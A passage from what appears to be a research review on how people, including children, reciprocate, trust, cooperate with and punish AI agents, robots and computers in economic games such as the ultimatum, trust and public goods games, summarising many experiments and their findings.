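In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. Niszczota and Antoniou expected participants to find it more appropriate to reject a stingy offer from a language model than the same offer from a person, but they found no clear difference. Participants did find it more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half the money when a model had made it. The researchers interpret this as disapproval of an AI that gives away too much of its owner's money.

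Participants had no clear objection to a language model rejecting offers on a person's behalf. So people may be more comfortable with an AI that protects its owner from a bad deal than with one that decides what the other side should get.

These are judgements about what is proper, and behaviour can differ. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues with repeated ultimatum games, in which people rejected low offers more often when they came from an AI than from a human, but rejected generous offers less often when they came from an AI. The result for generous offers is the reverse of the ratings.

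### Why an owner helps in some experiments

In every experiment that compared the two, people got less when an AI acted for them than when they acted directly. The table gives the loss as a percentage of what they got when acting directly.

| Experiment | Measure | Loss when an AI acts for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Von Schenk and colleagues | How often people shared | 19–21% |
| Dvorak and colleagues | Points returned after trust | 8% |
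| Dvorak and colleagues | Offers in the ultimatum game | 6% |
| Godazgar and colleagues | Earnings with the delegate description | 17% |

The experiments' measures are too different to rank them, but the results agree on the direction. They conflict on whether people treat an AI better when they know that a person receives its earnings. People clearly did in the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, where sharing rose from 14.5 percent with no information to about 24 percent with a human recipient, closing about 60 percent of the gap with a human partner. If the delegate description had closed the same share of the gap in the experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, the gap would have narrowed by about 9.6 pence, just outside their interval. The experiment by Dvorak and colleagues can't help settle this, because its ChatGPT always acted for a person.

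One explanation is that the person was easier to overlook in the bargaining experiment. Von Schenk and colleagues told participants exactly who would receive the machine's earnings. In the bargaining experiment, participants in the delegate groups read that a player "might have" delegated, and the screen then showed only the label "AI" for ten rounds. The check at the end asked them to identify the labels, so it didn't test whether they remembered the person behind the AI.

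The type of decision probably matters too. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 participants at the University of Osaka bargained over 100 points for ten rounds. A third faced another participant and the rest faced GPT-5.4. Players took turns making offers, and each delay shrank the payoffs. For half of those facing the AI, its points didn't affect anyone's payment. The other half each had a 50 percent chance of being paid based on an AI's earnings instead of their own.

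| | Human opponent | AI, nobody earns | AI, a person may earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer to the opponent, out of 100 | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Accepted the opponent's opening offer when it was below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

The possibility that another person would benefit from the AI's points made no difference to what people offered, but it made them much less willing to reject a low offer. This happened even though the instructions never said outright that giving points to the AI could help another participant, and people had to work that out from the rule about their own payment.

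Fu and colleagues suggest that proposers had little reason to be generous because moving first is such a strong advantage in this game. A simpler explanation is that an offer is partly a guess about what the other side will accept, and having an owner doesn't change what the AI will accept. A rejection directly takes money away from somebody, so it matters more whether that somebody is real, and the same is true of sharing in a dictator game. This would explain why having an owner made a large difference in von Schenk and colleagues' study but little in Godazgar and colleagues' study, where players spent their time making and countering proposals.

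Participants rejected 18 of 129 low offers when nobody earned the AI's points and 3 of 126 when somebody might. This difference needs to be tested in a larger sample, because each third of the sample had only 26 people and the comparison counts about five decisions from each of them as if they came from different people.

This explanation also only partly fits other evidence. Ozkes and colleagues found people more willing to give up higher payoffs when an algorithm's earnings went to a human, which is consistent with the idea that owners matter. But in the American trust game of Karpus and colleagues, people exploited the AI even though returning trust is a direct decision and they had read that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. People may care less about an institution than about a person.

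Country doesn't explain the conflict between von Schenk and colleagues and Godazgar and colleagues, since both recruited Americans through the same online platform. The year alone doesn't explain it either, because Fu and colleagues ran their sessions in March 2026 and found that ownership affected rejections. Time may still matter, because people who now meet AI agents working for companies and customers may assume that any AI acts for somebody. Participants in the independent-agent groups would then also have had an owner in mind, so mentioning a person would add little. No experiment has tested this by asking people, in the same game, who they think receives the AI's earnings before telling them.

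### What it costs to send an AI

Someone who lets an AI negotiate for them gains if it bargains well enough to more than make up for the worse treatment it receives. In the three-player game, a player labelled AI earned £0.73 and a player labelled Human earned £0.88, which suggests that an AI would need to earn about a fifth more than its owner could, if both were treated equally, to break even. This estimate assumes that other people would cut a skilled agent's earnings by the same proportion as they cut those of people labelled AI.

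Some potential partners may refuse to deal with the AI at all. In *For What It's Worth*, 480 people played an ultimatum game where responders could choose to bargain with a human, a human advised by an AI, or an AI acting for a human who did nothing. Most chose a human opponent, and Fu and colleagues report that many did so even when it cost them money. A buyer or tenant whose AI makes the first contact could lose deals this way without learning why.

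These disadvantages also give people a reason to hide the AI. Under the conditions Dvorak and colleagues tested, people who disclosed using AI were treated worse, while people who might have used it secretly were treated the same as everyone else. Dvorak and colleagues warn that the transparency required by laws such as the European Union's AI Act may backfire unless something also raises public trust in AI, such as rigorous independent testing. Without that, people who follow the disclosure rules would be treated worse than people who hide their use of AI.

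Secret delegation also works only while others give strangers the benefit of the doubt. If they started treating every unidentified partner as a possible AI, people who make their own decisions would get worse terms too.

Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that those who do disclose also state who receives the AI's earnings. The experiments support this best for decisions that directly affect the owner, such as whether to share money or reject the AI's offer. Naming the owner seems less likely to improve other people's offers. A person could therefore do better with an agent that makes a reasonable first offer in their name than with one that waits for proposals. In the Osaka experiment, GPT-5.4 nearly always opened by offering 40 of the 100 points, and participants hardly ever rejected this offer when a person might receive the AI's earnings.

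## Children and robots

Children reciprocate with one another by about the age of six. In *Young children display an increase in prosocial donating*, Messer, Burgess and colleagues (2017) let six-year-olds choose whether a partner got one reward or two, without losing anything themselves, and found that the choice depended on how generous the partner had been. By ten, children also return less tangible favours. In *I'm not a little kid anymore!*, Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021) had children aged 6, 8 and 10 do a visual task with an adult, and the 10-year-olds went along with the adult's answers more if the adult had often adopted theirs.

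Children's understanding of other minds also seems to matter for reciprocity. Vaish, Hepach and Tomasello (2018) found that young children repay people more generously when the benefit was intentional. In *The Development of Theory of Mind and Positive and Negative Reciprocity*, Schug, Takagishi and colleagues (2016) had preschoolers play a face-to-face ultimatum game and then a dictator game, and tested whether each child understood that people can hold false beliefs. Children who understood this were more likely to give generously after a fair offer, but no more or less likely to reject an unfair one. If this understanding causes the generosity, a child who sees no mind in a robot would still refuse its unfair offers but feel little need to repay its fair ones.

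### The same game with a robot and with a child

In *Children's Reciprocity and Relationship Formation With a Robot Across Age*, Leisten, Heyselaar and colleagues (2025) had 147 children aged 5 to 12 play repeated ultimatum games with a social robot and with another child. The players took turns making the offer, so the researchers could observe repayment as well as punishment. For example, if the robot offers two stickers out of ten, the child can refuse, or accept and then offer the robot two in the next round.

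Children reciprocated about as much with the robot as with the other child. Those aged 8 to 10 reciprocated less than younger and older children, with both partners. This suggests that children played with the robot as they usually play, because fascination with robots alone would not produce the same age pattern. The reason for the lower rate at ages 8 to 10 is less clear. Other research on how children's play in the ultimatum game changes with age has produced mixed results (Bueno-Guerra, Leiva and colleagues, 2016, *Do sex and age affect strategic behavior and inequity aversion in children?*).

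The children also answered a survey about how close they felt to the robot, how much they trusted it and how supportive they found it. These answers changed with age too. The survey measures something different from the game, since a child can reciprocate a good offer without feeling close to the partner. In a repeated game, a child may also make a good offer to get another one back.

In *It Does Not Matter Who You Are* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020), 5- and 6-year-olds played an ultimatum game with either another child or a humanoid robot. They played much the same way with both partners and gave similar reasons for their choices. When asked about their partner's mental and physical properties, they credited the robot with some mental states, but fewer than they credited to a child, so they were not simply mistaking it for one.

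The children's reasons may explain why the partner mattered so little. They tended to call a division fair only if each side got exactly five, and they defended their choices by pointing to the amounts or to equality. Someone who follows the rule "half each" can apply it to any partner without deciding whether the partner has feelings.

Children may also apply reciprocity norms to puppets. In *Do Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder Share Fairly and Reciprocally?*, children took turns with a puppet at dividing eight stickers. Typically developing children offered the puppet 3.7 stickers on average on their first turn and were more likely than autistic children to reciprocate its offers. If children treat a robot and another child similarly, they may therefore be doing so as much because they readily play along as because of what they think of robots.

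### Watching how a robot treats somebody else

People also reward and punish partners for how they have treated others, which researchers call indirect reciprocity. Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*, tested this with 131 children aged 8 to 10 at a school in Western Europe, using a Stag Hunt with LEGO bricks. The child and the robot each start with three bricks and decide whether to play them:

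- If both play, each ends up with five.
- If neither plays, each keeps three.
- If only one plays, that player loses all three bricks and the other keeps three.

Each child first watched the robot play with another child, whom the researchers had privately told to cooperate. Half the children saw the robot cooperate too, and half saw it announce "I will not play" and the other child lose their bricks. The watching child then played with the robot, and added any bricks they had to a tower the children were building together.

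After seeing the robot cooperate, 81 percent of the children cooperated with it, compared with 36 percent after seeing it defect. With 58 children in each group, the difference is roughly estimated at 29 to 61 percentage points, which is large even at the low end.

It is harder to tell whether the children were rewarding the robot or just predicting its next move. Playing earns five bricks or none, and not playing earns three for certain, so a child who cares only about bricks should play if the chance that the robot will play exceeds 60 percent. Seeing the robot cooperate is a good reason to raise that estimate. Kindness could also lead a child to play, by lowering the chance required. In the formula from the opening section, a child who puts a weight of 0.35 on the robot's bricks should play once the chance exceeds 39 percent. Neto and colleagues acknowledge that trust plays a role in this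 game and suggest separating it from reciprocity in future experiments. No group watched and then played with a person, so the results do not show whether a child with the robot's record would have fared better.

The robot always cooperated in the second game, so children who refused to play lost out on two bricks. Neto and colleagues also simulated what would happen if the robot kept meeting new children, each of whom had watched the previous game. Their figures make it possible to work out who gains:

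| Robot's policy | Robot's average bricks per game | Child's average bricks per game |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 4.05 | 4.62 |
| Always defects | 3.00 | 1.92 |

The children and the robot both do better when the robot is cooperative, and the children gain more. The children do badly with the robot that always defects because about a third of them trust it anyway and lose all their bricks.

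A robot that learns by trial and error may not discover that cooperating earns more in the long run. After it defects, only 36 percent of the next children cooperate, so if it then cooperates, it earns an average of 1.8 bricks instead of the 3 it could have kept. Cooperation therefore looks like a mistake, but the low payoff results from the earlier defection, and the robot recovers the loss within two more games if it keeps cooperating. Two of the three learning algorithms that Neto and colleagues tried cooperated in 93 to 95 percent of rounds, and the third in about 60 percent. The researchers had tuned the two successful ones to cooperate as much as possible, so an untuned robot may do worse.

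### What children think a robot deserves

Children distinguish more sharply between robots and people when researchers ask for judgements. *When it is ok to give the Robot Less* (2023) covers two experiments with 273 children aged 4 to 9. The children heard about somebody who shared items equally between two recipients, had one left over, and gave it to one of them, a child, instead of throwing it away. The recipient who missed out was either another child or a robot.

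The task separates fairness from generosity because the recipient who missed out would have got nothing either way. Children thought the unequal division was fairer when the robot missed out than when a child did, and in the second experiment they expected a child to be more upset than a robot. The difference between their judgments of the two cases grew with age.

*Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, 2025) examines the reasons for such judgements. In the first experiment, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard stories in which somebody pushed over a character named Drew or called him a mean name. Drew was a boy, a robot or a toy bear. Children rated how much this hurt Drew and what Drew could think and feel. In the second experiment, 156 adults answered the same questions. The table gives average ratings from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot).

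| | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children: can think, plan and control himself | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| Children: can feel | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Children: was hurt | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Adults: can think, plan and control himself | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Adults: can feel | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Adults: was hurt | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Adults and children differed most over whether the robot was hurt and whether it could feel at all. Adults thought it could feel almost nothing, about as little as a toy bear, though they granted it a good deal of agency. Children thought it could feel more than the bear but less than the boy. They also thought mistreating the robot deserved about as much punishment as mistreating the boy.

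The children's rating of the robot's hurt should be discounted somewhat, because they also gave the toy bear 2.04. Some may have been pretending, or may tend to say yes to an adult's questions. When Reinecke and colleagues counted only yes and no answers, children did not distinguish between the three characters on whether they were hurt.

Their remaining experiments with children covered further judgements and donations to a boy, a robot and other recipients. Across the three experiments, the 415 children generally treated robots as having moral standing. Older children, whose answers were closer to those of adults, were less likely to think that robots can feel and correspondingly gave them less moral standing.

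A five-year-old who believes a robot can be happy has a reason to repay it that most adults lack, because the child would expect the robot to benefit.

*Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that preschoolers judged robots partly by how the robots had behaved. Children saw a vehicle heading towards one or more people or robots and decided whether to press a switch to divert it towards others. They knew which characters had behaved well or badly, and after each choice they rated how appropriate it was. In the first study, with 36 children aged about five and a half in Changsha, China, the characters had followed or broken everyday rules such as waiting in line. The second study used moral behaviour instead.

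In both studies, the characters' past behaviour strongly influenced whom the children saved. Children rated their choices about rule-breaking robots and people similarly. But they thought it more appropriate to save an immoral person than an immoral robot, although they rated saving a moral person and a moral robot similarly. Children may therefore think that people still deserve protection after behaving badly, while robots have to earn it. Zeng and colleagues call the difference between the two studies suggestive, because a direct test of it was not statistically significant.

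### Why play and judgement can differ

Age explains some of the disagreement between the game experiments and the judgement experiments. Di Dio and colleagues tested 5- and 6-year-olds, who are young enough to see relatively little difference between a child and a robot when they judge fairness. Leisten and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile, because their participants were as old as 12 and still reciprocated with the robot much as they did with a child.

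The questions also differ. In the ultimatum game, a child who gets a bad offer is defending their own share and can resent the offer without thinking that the robot enjoys its larger one. When researchers ask whether it is fair for a robot to miss out, the child has nothing at stake and has to consider whether the robot would mind. Adults show a similar split. Respondents in a study by Lima and colleagues wanted to punish machines even though they attributed no mental states to them.

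A robot in the room can also reply, move and wait its turn, whereas children in the judgement experiments mostly met the robot as a character in a story, picture or video. Treating a talking partner as an object during a game takes more effort than saying afterwards that it has no feelings.

How children are asked to answer may also matter. Zeng and colleagues found weak evidence that children intervened more often in scenarios with people than in scenarios with robots, even where their ratings of those choices did not differ. The result depended on which statistical model the researchers used. Still, it shows that a yes-or-no choice and a rating can lead to different conclusions about the same child on the same question.

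A small experiment that finds "similar" behaviour may have missed a moderate difference between partners. Karpus and colleagues' study in Japan could have missed one even with 600 adults. Differences are also harder to detect in children, because they vary a great deal from one another and can play only a few rounds before they tire.

### Whether favours bind children more easily

Very young children help robots freely. Martin and colleagues had a humanoid robot play a xylophone and drop the stick in front of 3-year-olds. Children usually handed the stick back if the robot reached for it, but were much less likely to if the robot seemed to have dropped it on purpose. *Young Children's Indiscriminate Helping Behavior Toward a Humanoid Robot* (2020) reports a follow-up with 82 children of the same age that varied how lifelike the robot was. For some children, the robot was called Kira and was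 presented as loving music, with ice cream as its favourite food. For others, it gave an ID number, said it got its energy from the wall, and appeared to speak only when the child pressed a button. Its voice was either friendly or flat.

None of this changed how much the children helped, so a 3-year-old's help seems to depend little on what the robot is like. This is goodwill rather than reciprocity, because the researchers did not vary whether the robot had done anything for the child.

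A robot may win children over by asking for favours instead of doing them. In *Can You Help Me?* (Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 100 children aged 6 to 10 played a tablet game in which the child and a robot each searched for gold on their own board. Every two minutes, the robot had a problem, such as a disconnected camera, and either said it would guess or asked the child for help. It described the problem either neutrally or with emotion, for example by saying it was scared.

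Children of all ages trusted the robot more if it asked for help. They also felt closer to an emotional robot if it asked for help. Helping did not reduce the children's own gold, since the boards were separate, so the experiment does not show how much they would sacrifice for the robot.

The extra trust has at least two possible explanations. People may come to like those they have helped. The children may also be reciprocating, because the robot treated their opinions as worth having when it asked for advice, and it followed their suggestion in the practice session. The 10-year-olds studied by Zonca and colleagues reciprocated the same sort of consideration from an adult. Telling the explanations apart would require a robot that asks for help and then ignores it.

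Children can also reciprocate with personal information. In *Getting acquainted*, a robot asked children ten questions about themselves and responded to each answer. One version always liked what the child liked, and the other twice preferred something else. Children disclosed more to the robot that always agreed, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that its agreement made the next disclosure feel less risky. A company could use such agreement to collect children's data or hold their attention, whether or not the children feel they owe the robot anything.

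These results make it plausible that favours create a sense of obligation more easily in children than in adults, but two developments have opposite effects as children grow older. They become better at recognising kind intentions and start to repay subtler favours, but they also become less inclined to believe that a robot has feelings. A 4-year-old may care about a robot without feeling indebted to it, while a 12-year-old may understand debts but doubt that anyone can owe one to a robot. If so, children would be most susceptible between those ages. The dip that Leisten and colleagues found at 8 to 10 does not fit that prediction, but they measured offers in a game, not a sense of obligation.

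Attachment may also fade. Van Straten et al. (2019), in *Child-Robot Relationship Formation*, reviewed 86 publications and found that children felt closer to robots that were responsive and interacted with them emotionally. *Robots as social companions?* (2025) followed 400 children aged 8 and 9 over five rounds of data collection and found no consistent relationship over time between seeing a robot as a companion and feeling that it was socially present. Flanagan and colleagues note that children's interest in educational robots declines, so a bond that appears in a ten-minute session may not last a school term.

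### Hidden operators and conversational AI

In several of these experiments, a person supplied the robot's apparent social skill. Neto and colleagues had a researcher outside the room trigger the robot's movements and recorded phrases. A hidden operator also controlled the robot for the 3-year-olds who returned the xylophone stick, even when the children seemed to be controlling it themselves. Human control keeps the robot's behaviour consistent, which makes comparisons cleaner, but it also removes the misunderstandings and irrelevant replies that might reduce a child's goodwill towards an autonomous robot.

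Flanagan and colleagues used an autonomous robot that generated its replies with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model that newer versions have since surpassed. Their experiment comes closest to the conversational AI that children can use now, but it measured trust and closeness, not whether children repay a favour. The robot also had a body and eyes that changed expression, and it sat at the table with the child. A chatbot on a phone lacks these features, but it can remember earlier conversations and be available every day, unlike a robot that a child meets for a single session.

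To test whether children repay conversational AI, an experiment would need to give them real help from a chatbot or a person, then let them give up something they want to keep, such as stickers. It would also need a group of children who received no help, because 3-year-olds are generous to robots that have done nothing for them.

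## Why people reciprocate with machines, or do not

A child who thinks a robot can be happy has an obvious reason to repay it. Most adults think a robot can feel almost nothing, yet 34 percent of the American second movers in the trust game gave up 30 points to return an AI's trust, and 75 percent did the same for a human. Both figures need explaining, and explanations that account well for one tend to account poorly for the other.

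### Habit

*Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) gives the best-known explanation for why people reciprocate with computers. Nass and Moon argue that people learn social rules, including politeness and reciprocity, so thoroughly that they apply them to computers without thinking, not because they sincerely take the computer for something like a person. Researchers call the wider theory Computers Are Social Actors.

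The standard example of reciprocity from habit is a study of politeness. Nass, Moon and Carney had people evaluate a computer, and those who answered on that computer gave more positive answers than those who answered the same questions on another computer or on paper. Few people would say that a computer minds a bad review, so habit is a natural explanation.

If people reciprocate out of habit, they should respond to a machine as they would to a person when it gives the same cues, whatever they believe about it. Fogg and Nass's participants fit this prediction, since they did extra work for the computer that had helped them. So do the players in *Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner's Dilemma*, who knew their opponent was a computer but cooperated about 60 percent of the time. They also adjusted to how much each side had contributed, as though the computer had worked for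 its share.

People reciprocate differently when researchers change only what they believe about their partner, so they do not seem to be following a mindless script. In the Freiburg dot experiment, participants stopped returning influence once they thought their partner was a computer, although the same kind of algorithm produced the guesses either way. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, people shared more when a human received the machine's earnings.

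De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, in *People's Biased Decisions to Trust and Cooperate with Agents that Express Emotions*, tested faces, a cue that ought to set off a social habit. Participants played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a virtual character. One version smiled after mutual cooperation and looked guilty after exploiting the participant, and the other did the reverse. Participants believed that either a computer program or another person controlled the character, but every character played tit-for-tat, starting with a defection.

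With a supposed human, participants cooperated 73 percent of the time when the face was cooperative and 55 percent when it was competitive. With a supposed program, the figures were 64 and 54 percent. De Melo and colleagues conclude that the faces work much better when people think a human is behind them, contrary to Computers Are Social Actors. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the direct test of whether the two effects (18 points and 10 points) differ gave a p-value of 0.49. The analysis also covers only 84 of the 126 participants, because the others never saw both expressions.

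Habit probably explains small courtesies better than it explains choices about money. Returning the favour to Fogg and Nass's computer took about 44 seconds of colour matching, which people may well do without reflection. In the trust game, people choose between 70 points and 100 after reading instructions that make clear who the partner is. Those who stop to think may notice that the usual rule of reciprocity may not apply.

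### Guilt without an injured party

Habit may explain why some people repay machines, and a lack of guilt may explain why so few do. In studies of bargaining, guilt usually means discomfort at having more than one's partner, and envy means discomfort at having less. *People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines* (de Melo and Gratch, 2015) found that only envy carries over to machines. *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) reached the same conclusion about guilt.

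If people feel envy but not guilt toward machines, they should keep the larger share after a machine has been kind but refuse a small share from a greedy one. The experiments roughly support this. American second movers returned an AI's trust less than half as often as a human's, whereas Eng and Yam's participants retaliated against an unfair algorithm about as often as against an unfair person. Vijayakumar and colleagues' participants punished the AI less than they punished people, so the prediction about envy is less certain.

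Guilt ratings point the same way. In games run by Karpus and colleagues, participants who exploited an AI reported feeling less guilty than those who exploited a person. But they gave these ratings after choosing, and someone who has just kept all the money has a motive to report little guilt, so the ratings can't establish that a lack of guilt caused the choice.

The usual explanation for the missing guilt is that a machine cannot suffer, which makes perceived experience, the ability to feel, the important part of mind perception. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, Cogoni, Fiuza and colleagues (2023) measured behaviour and collected ratings of both parts of mind perception. Forty-one men played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each of three opponents: a human, a computer and a roulette wheel. The participant always moved first. The same algorithm controlled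 all three opponents, answering cooperation with cooperation 67 percent of the time and defection with defection 90 percent of the time. Participants were not told how the computer worked.

| Opponent | Cooperative moves out of 30 | Agency (1 to 7) | Experience (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.4 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Computer | 12.8 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Roulette wheel | 9.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Participants thought the computer could feel no more than the roulette wheel could, but they cooperated with it as much as with the human. So people don't have to think a partner has feelings to cooperate with it in this game. Perceived feeling may still matter for repayment, because a participant who moves first is trusting the opponent and has no fresh favour to return. Guilt is relevant to the second mover, who can take advantage of a partner that has already cooperated. The results fit the wider pattern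 that people readily trust machines but are reluctant to repay them.

Differences between individuals were less consistent. Among men who encountered the roulette wheel before the computer, those who gave low experience ratings defected more against the computer than against the human, but those who gave the very lowest ratings defected less. With so few participants, neither result deserves much weight.

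### Whether a programmed favour is a favour

People might also withhold repayment because they don't think the machine meant to be kind. If so, they should respond less strongly to both kindness and unkindness, whereas a lack of guilt should weaken only repayment. Blount's finding that responders accepted unequal splits more readily when they came from a random draw fits the prediction about unkindness.

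*Oxytocin and vasopressin modulation of prisoner's dilemma strategies* found that people played tit-for-tat less often against a computer than against a human, and cooperated unconditionally more often. The paper gives two possible reasons. People may not see a computer's defection as a breach of trust, because they think the computer did not intend it. Or they may think a computer can't learn, so punishing it would not change its behavior. Anwar and Georgalos estimated a similar shift towards unconditional cooperation among people who chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round, although that estimate depends on few defections.

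In brain-scan studies reviewed by de Melo and colleagues, regions involved in working out another person's beliefs and intentions were more active when participants played against humans than against computers. The games included rock–paper–scissors, the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. In one of the studies, by Kircher and colleagues, participants cooperated equally often with both opponents, even though their brain activity showed the usual difference. So people can cooperate with a computer as they would with a person without attributing a mind to it.

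The evidence that intention matters when people repay kindness is poor. If people repaid only intended kindness, they should have repaid a machine less than a human in the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, but they did not clearly do so when the machine earned money for a person. However, reciprocity in that game was weak even between humans, and participants may have credited the programmer with the machine's kindness.

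A clean test would give the machine's earnings to the same person in every condition and vary only whether the machine could have chosen otherwise. None of these experiments does that, so for now the evidence better supports intention as a reason people forgive machines than as a reason they don't repay them.

### Expecting the machine to respond

In repeated games, a player who feels nothing for the partner may still cooperate because they expect the partner to respond to what they do. Cooperation with a machine can therefore reflect a belief about how the machine works rather than a social attitude toward it.

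*The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior* reports that people cooperated less with a computer than with a human in games averaging 50 trials. In interviews afterwards, some participants said they could influence a human partner's decisions but not those of the computer, which they thought responded at random. That belief gave them a good reason to defect, but it was wrong, since the computer played tit-for-tat in 80 percent of trials.

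The same reasoning offers a plain account of the roulette experiment. Each player received €2 if both cooperated and €1 if both defected, while a lone defector received €3 and a lone cooperator nothing. Against the algorithm that the participants actually faced, a first mover could expect:

- 0.67 × €2 = €1.34 from cooperating
- 0.10 × €3 + 0.90 × €1 = €1.20 from defecting

If the wheel really landed on cooperation at random half the time, cooperating with it would earn €1 on average and defecting would earn €2. A selfish player who thought that the human and the computer responded to moves, but the wheel did not, would cooperate with the first two and defect against the wheel. Cogoni and colleagues interpret the similar treatment of computer and human as a sign that participants saw the computer as humanlike. But participants only needed to believe that the computer reacted to them, and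 their agency ratings suggest they did.

Expectations about what a partner will do can't explain behavior in the trust game, because the second mover already knows what the partner did and will never meet it again. Pure self-interest would lead someone to keep the AI's 100 points, but it would also lead them to keep a human's.

### Matching a computer by mistake

Some of what researchers call reciprocity may come from players misunderstanding the game. In the public goods game, a player earns the most by contributing nothing, however much the others contribute. If the other players are computers that earn nothing, contributing doesn't benefit them either.

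Andreoni's *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995) was the first systematic attempt to separate kindness from confusion. In one version, he paid each group of five fixed prizes by rank: the player who contributed least got $0.95, the next got $0.87, and so on. Contributions in that version could not increase the group's total earnings, so he counted them as confusion. He concluded that about half of all cooperation came from people who understood that they could free-ride and chose not to.

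In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) had 20 students in Arizona play a public goods game in groups of four people, and another 32 each play with three computers. In each of ten rounds, a player had 50 tokens. A token was worth one cent to a player who kept it and half a cent to each member of the group if the player contributed it. Students grouped with computers knew it, and before each choice they saw how much the computers would contribute and read that their own decision could not change this.

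Students contributed 52.8 percent of their tokens in human groups and 28.6 percent in computer groups. Houser and Kurzban infer that confusion accounts for 54 percent of the cooperation among humans (28.6 ÷ 52.8). Over the ten rounds, contributions fell from 62 to 51 percent with humans and from 46 to 14 percent with computers. Houser and Kurzban conclude that players gradually becoming less confused could explain the whole decline in human groups. In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments: Comment*, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008) withheld the information players needed to understand the game. They found that learning under these conditions explained a smaller share of the change in contributions, 41 percent, which they treat as a lower bound.

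Houser and Kurzban note that students might also contribute to computers because they want to leave the researchers with more money, want to avoid looking greedy to them, or don't believe the instructions. Each of these would make their 54 percent estimate too high.

Houser and Kurzban also say 54 percent could be too low, because the game's incentives may have been easier to see with computer groupmates. If so, students in the human groups were more confused than those in the computer groups.

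*Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) examined whether people match what computers contribute. Researchers often ask participants how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by their groupmates, and classify those who give more when others give more as conditional cooperators. The study found the same behavioural types when the groupmates were computers. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half the participants were conditional cooperators, and they were more likely than free riders to misunderstand the game. Burton-Chellew explains in *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016) that many seemed to think generosity would earn them money.

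In a larger experiment, Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) had 845 people in Lausanne each face human and computer groupmates separately (*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*). The computers contributed random amounts, and before playing with them participants had to click a button confirming that they understood they were in a group with the computer only.

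| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution out of 20 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |

Someone who matches others out of fairness should match people and give computers nothing. Only 7 percent of participants fit this pattern, while 65 percent cooperated conditionally with both. When the form was prefilled with zeros, 70 percent of the 64 people who received it still changed the entries and paid to cooperate with the computers in some way.

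Besides confusion, habit could explain why people cooperate with computers. Burton-Chellew and colleagues accept that people may have internalised cooperation so deeply that they practise it even where it benefits nobody. They cite a study in which participants who said they had treated computers like humans cooperated more with them. This explanation is close to Nass and Moon's theory. But these participants were reading dry instructions about random numbers, which offer fewer social cues to trigger a habit than a conversation with a robot or chatbot would.

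Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, tried to remove participants' confusion by giving them extra training and requiring them to answer a quiz correctly before continuing. Afterwards, only 2.5 percent of participants in one experiment and 4 percent in the other misunderstood how to maximise their own earnings. Participants contributed more when playing with humans than with computers, and the mix of behavioural types also differed. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences are crucial in human groups, and that social norms may be the main reason people contribute when playing with computers.

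Two replies in the same journal disputed this. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74 percent of participants in the second experiment still failed the comprehension question from the 2016 study. Participants had to say whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a round depends on what the others contribute, and the right answer is no. In their own question, Wang and colleagues gave a specific total for the others' contributions and asked how much to contribute to earn the most. Strømland and colleagues suggest that someone could answer this correctly and still believe that their contribution influences what others do in the same round.

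The 2016 question is more abstract, so it may be confusing. If it is, answers to it should have little to do with behaviour, but the sample of 72 was too small to test this. Strømland and colleagues prefer a study of 2,042 people. About 40 percent of them got a question like Wang and colleagues' wrong, and those who did behaved differently from those who got it right.

Fosgaard and Wengström argue in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (2024) that Wang and colleagues can't show their training reduced confusion, because they had no comparison group with ordinary instructions. They also point out that participants kept contributing substantially to computers. Wang and colleagues answered in *Reply to Strømland et al.* (2024) that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

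Perhaps the strongest evidence against confusion comes from Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023). In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, telling some participants which strategies maximise their own income and the group's had no significant effect on contributions. But *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* found that contributions declined most when people could see their own earnings, whether or not they could see what their groupmates gave. More than half of those participants also said they were trying to make as much money as possible.

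Wang and colleagues' title overstates their result, because participants behaved differently with humans but still paid to cooperate with computers. How much of that payment comes from confusion depends on the instructions, the number of rounds and how researchers measure understanding. The safest lesson for AI experiments is that matching an AI's contributions in a public goods game doesn't show that people feel they owe it anything, since they also match random numbers. Confusion can also hide a machine penalty, because if two thirds of participants respond mechanically to any groupmate, the label "AI" can change only what the other third do.

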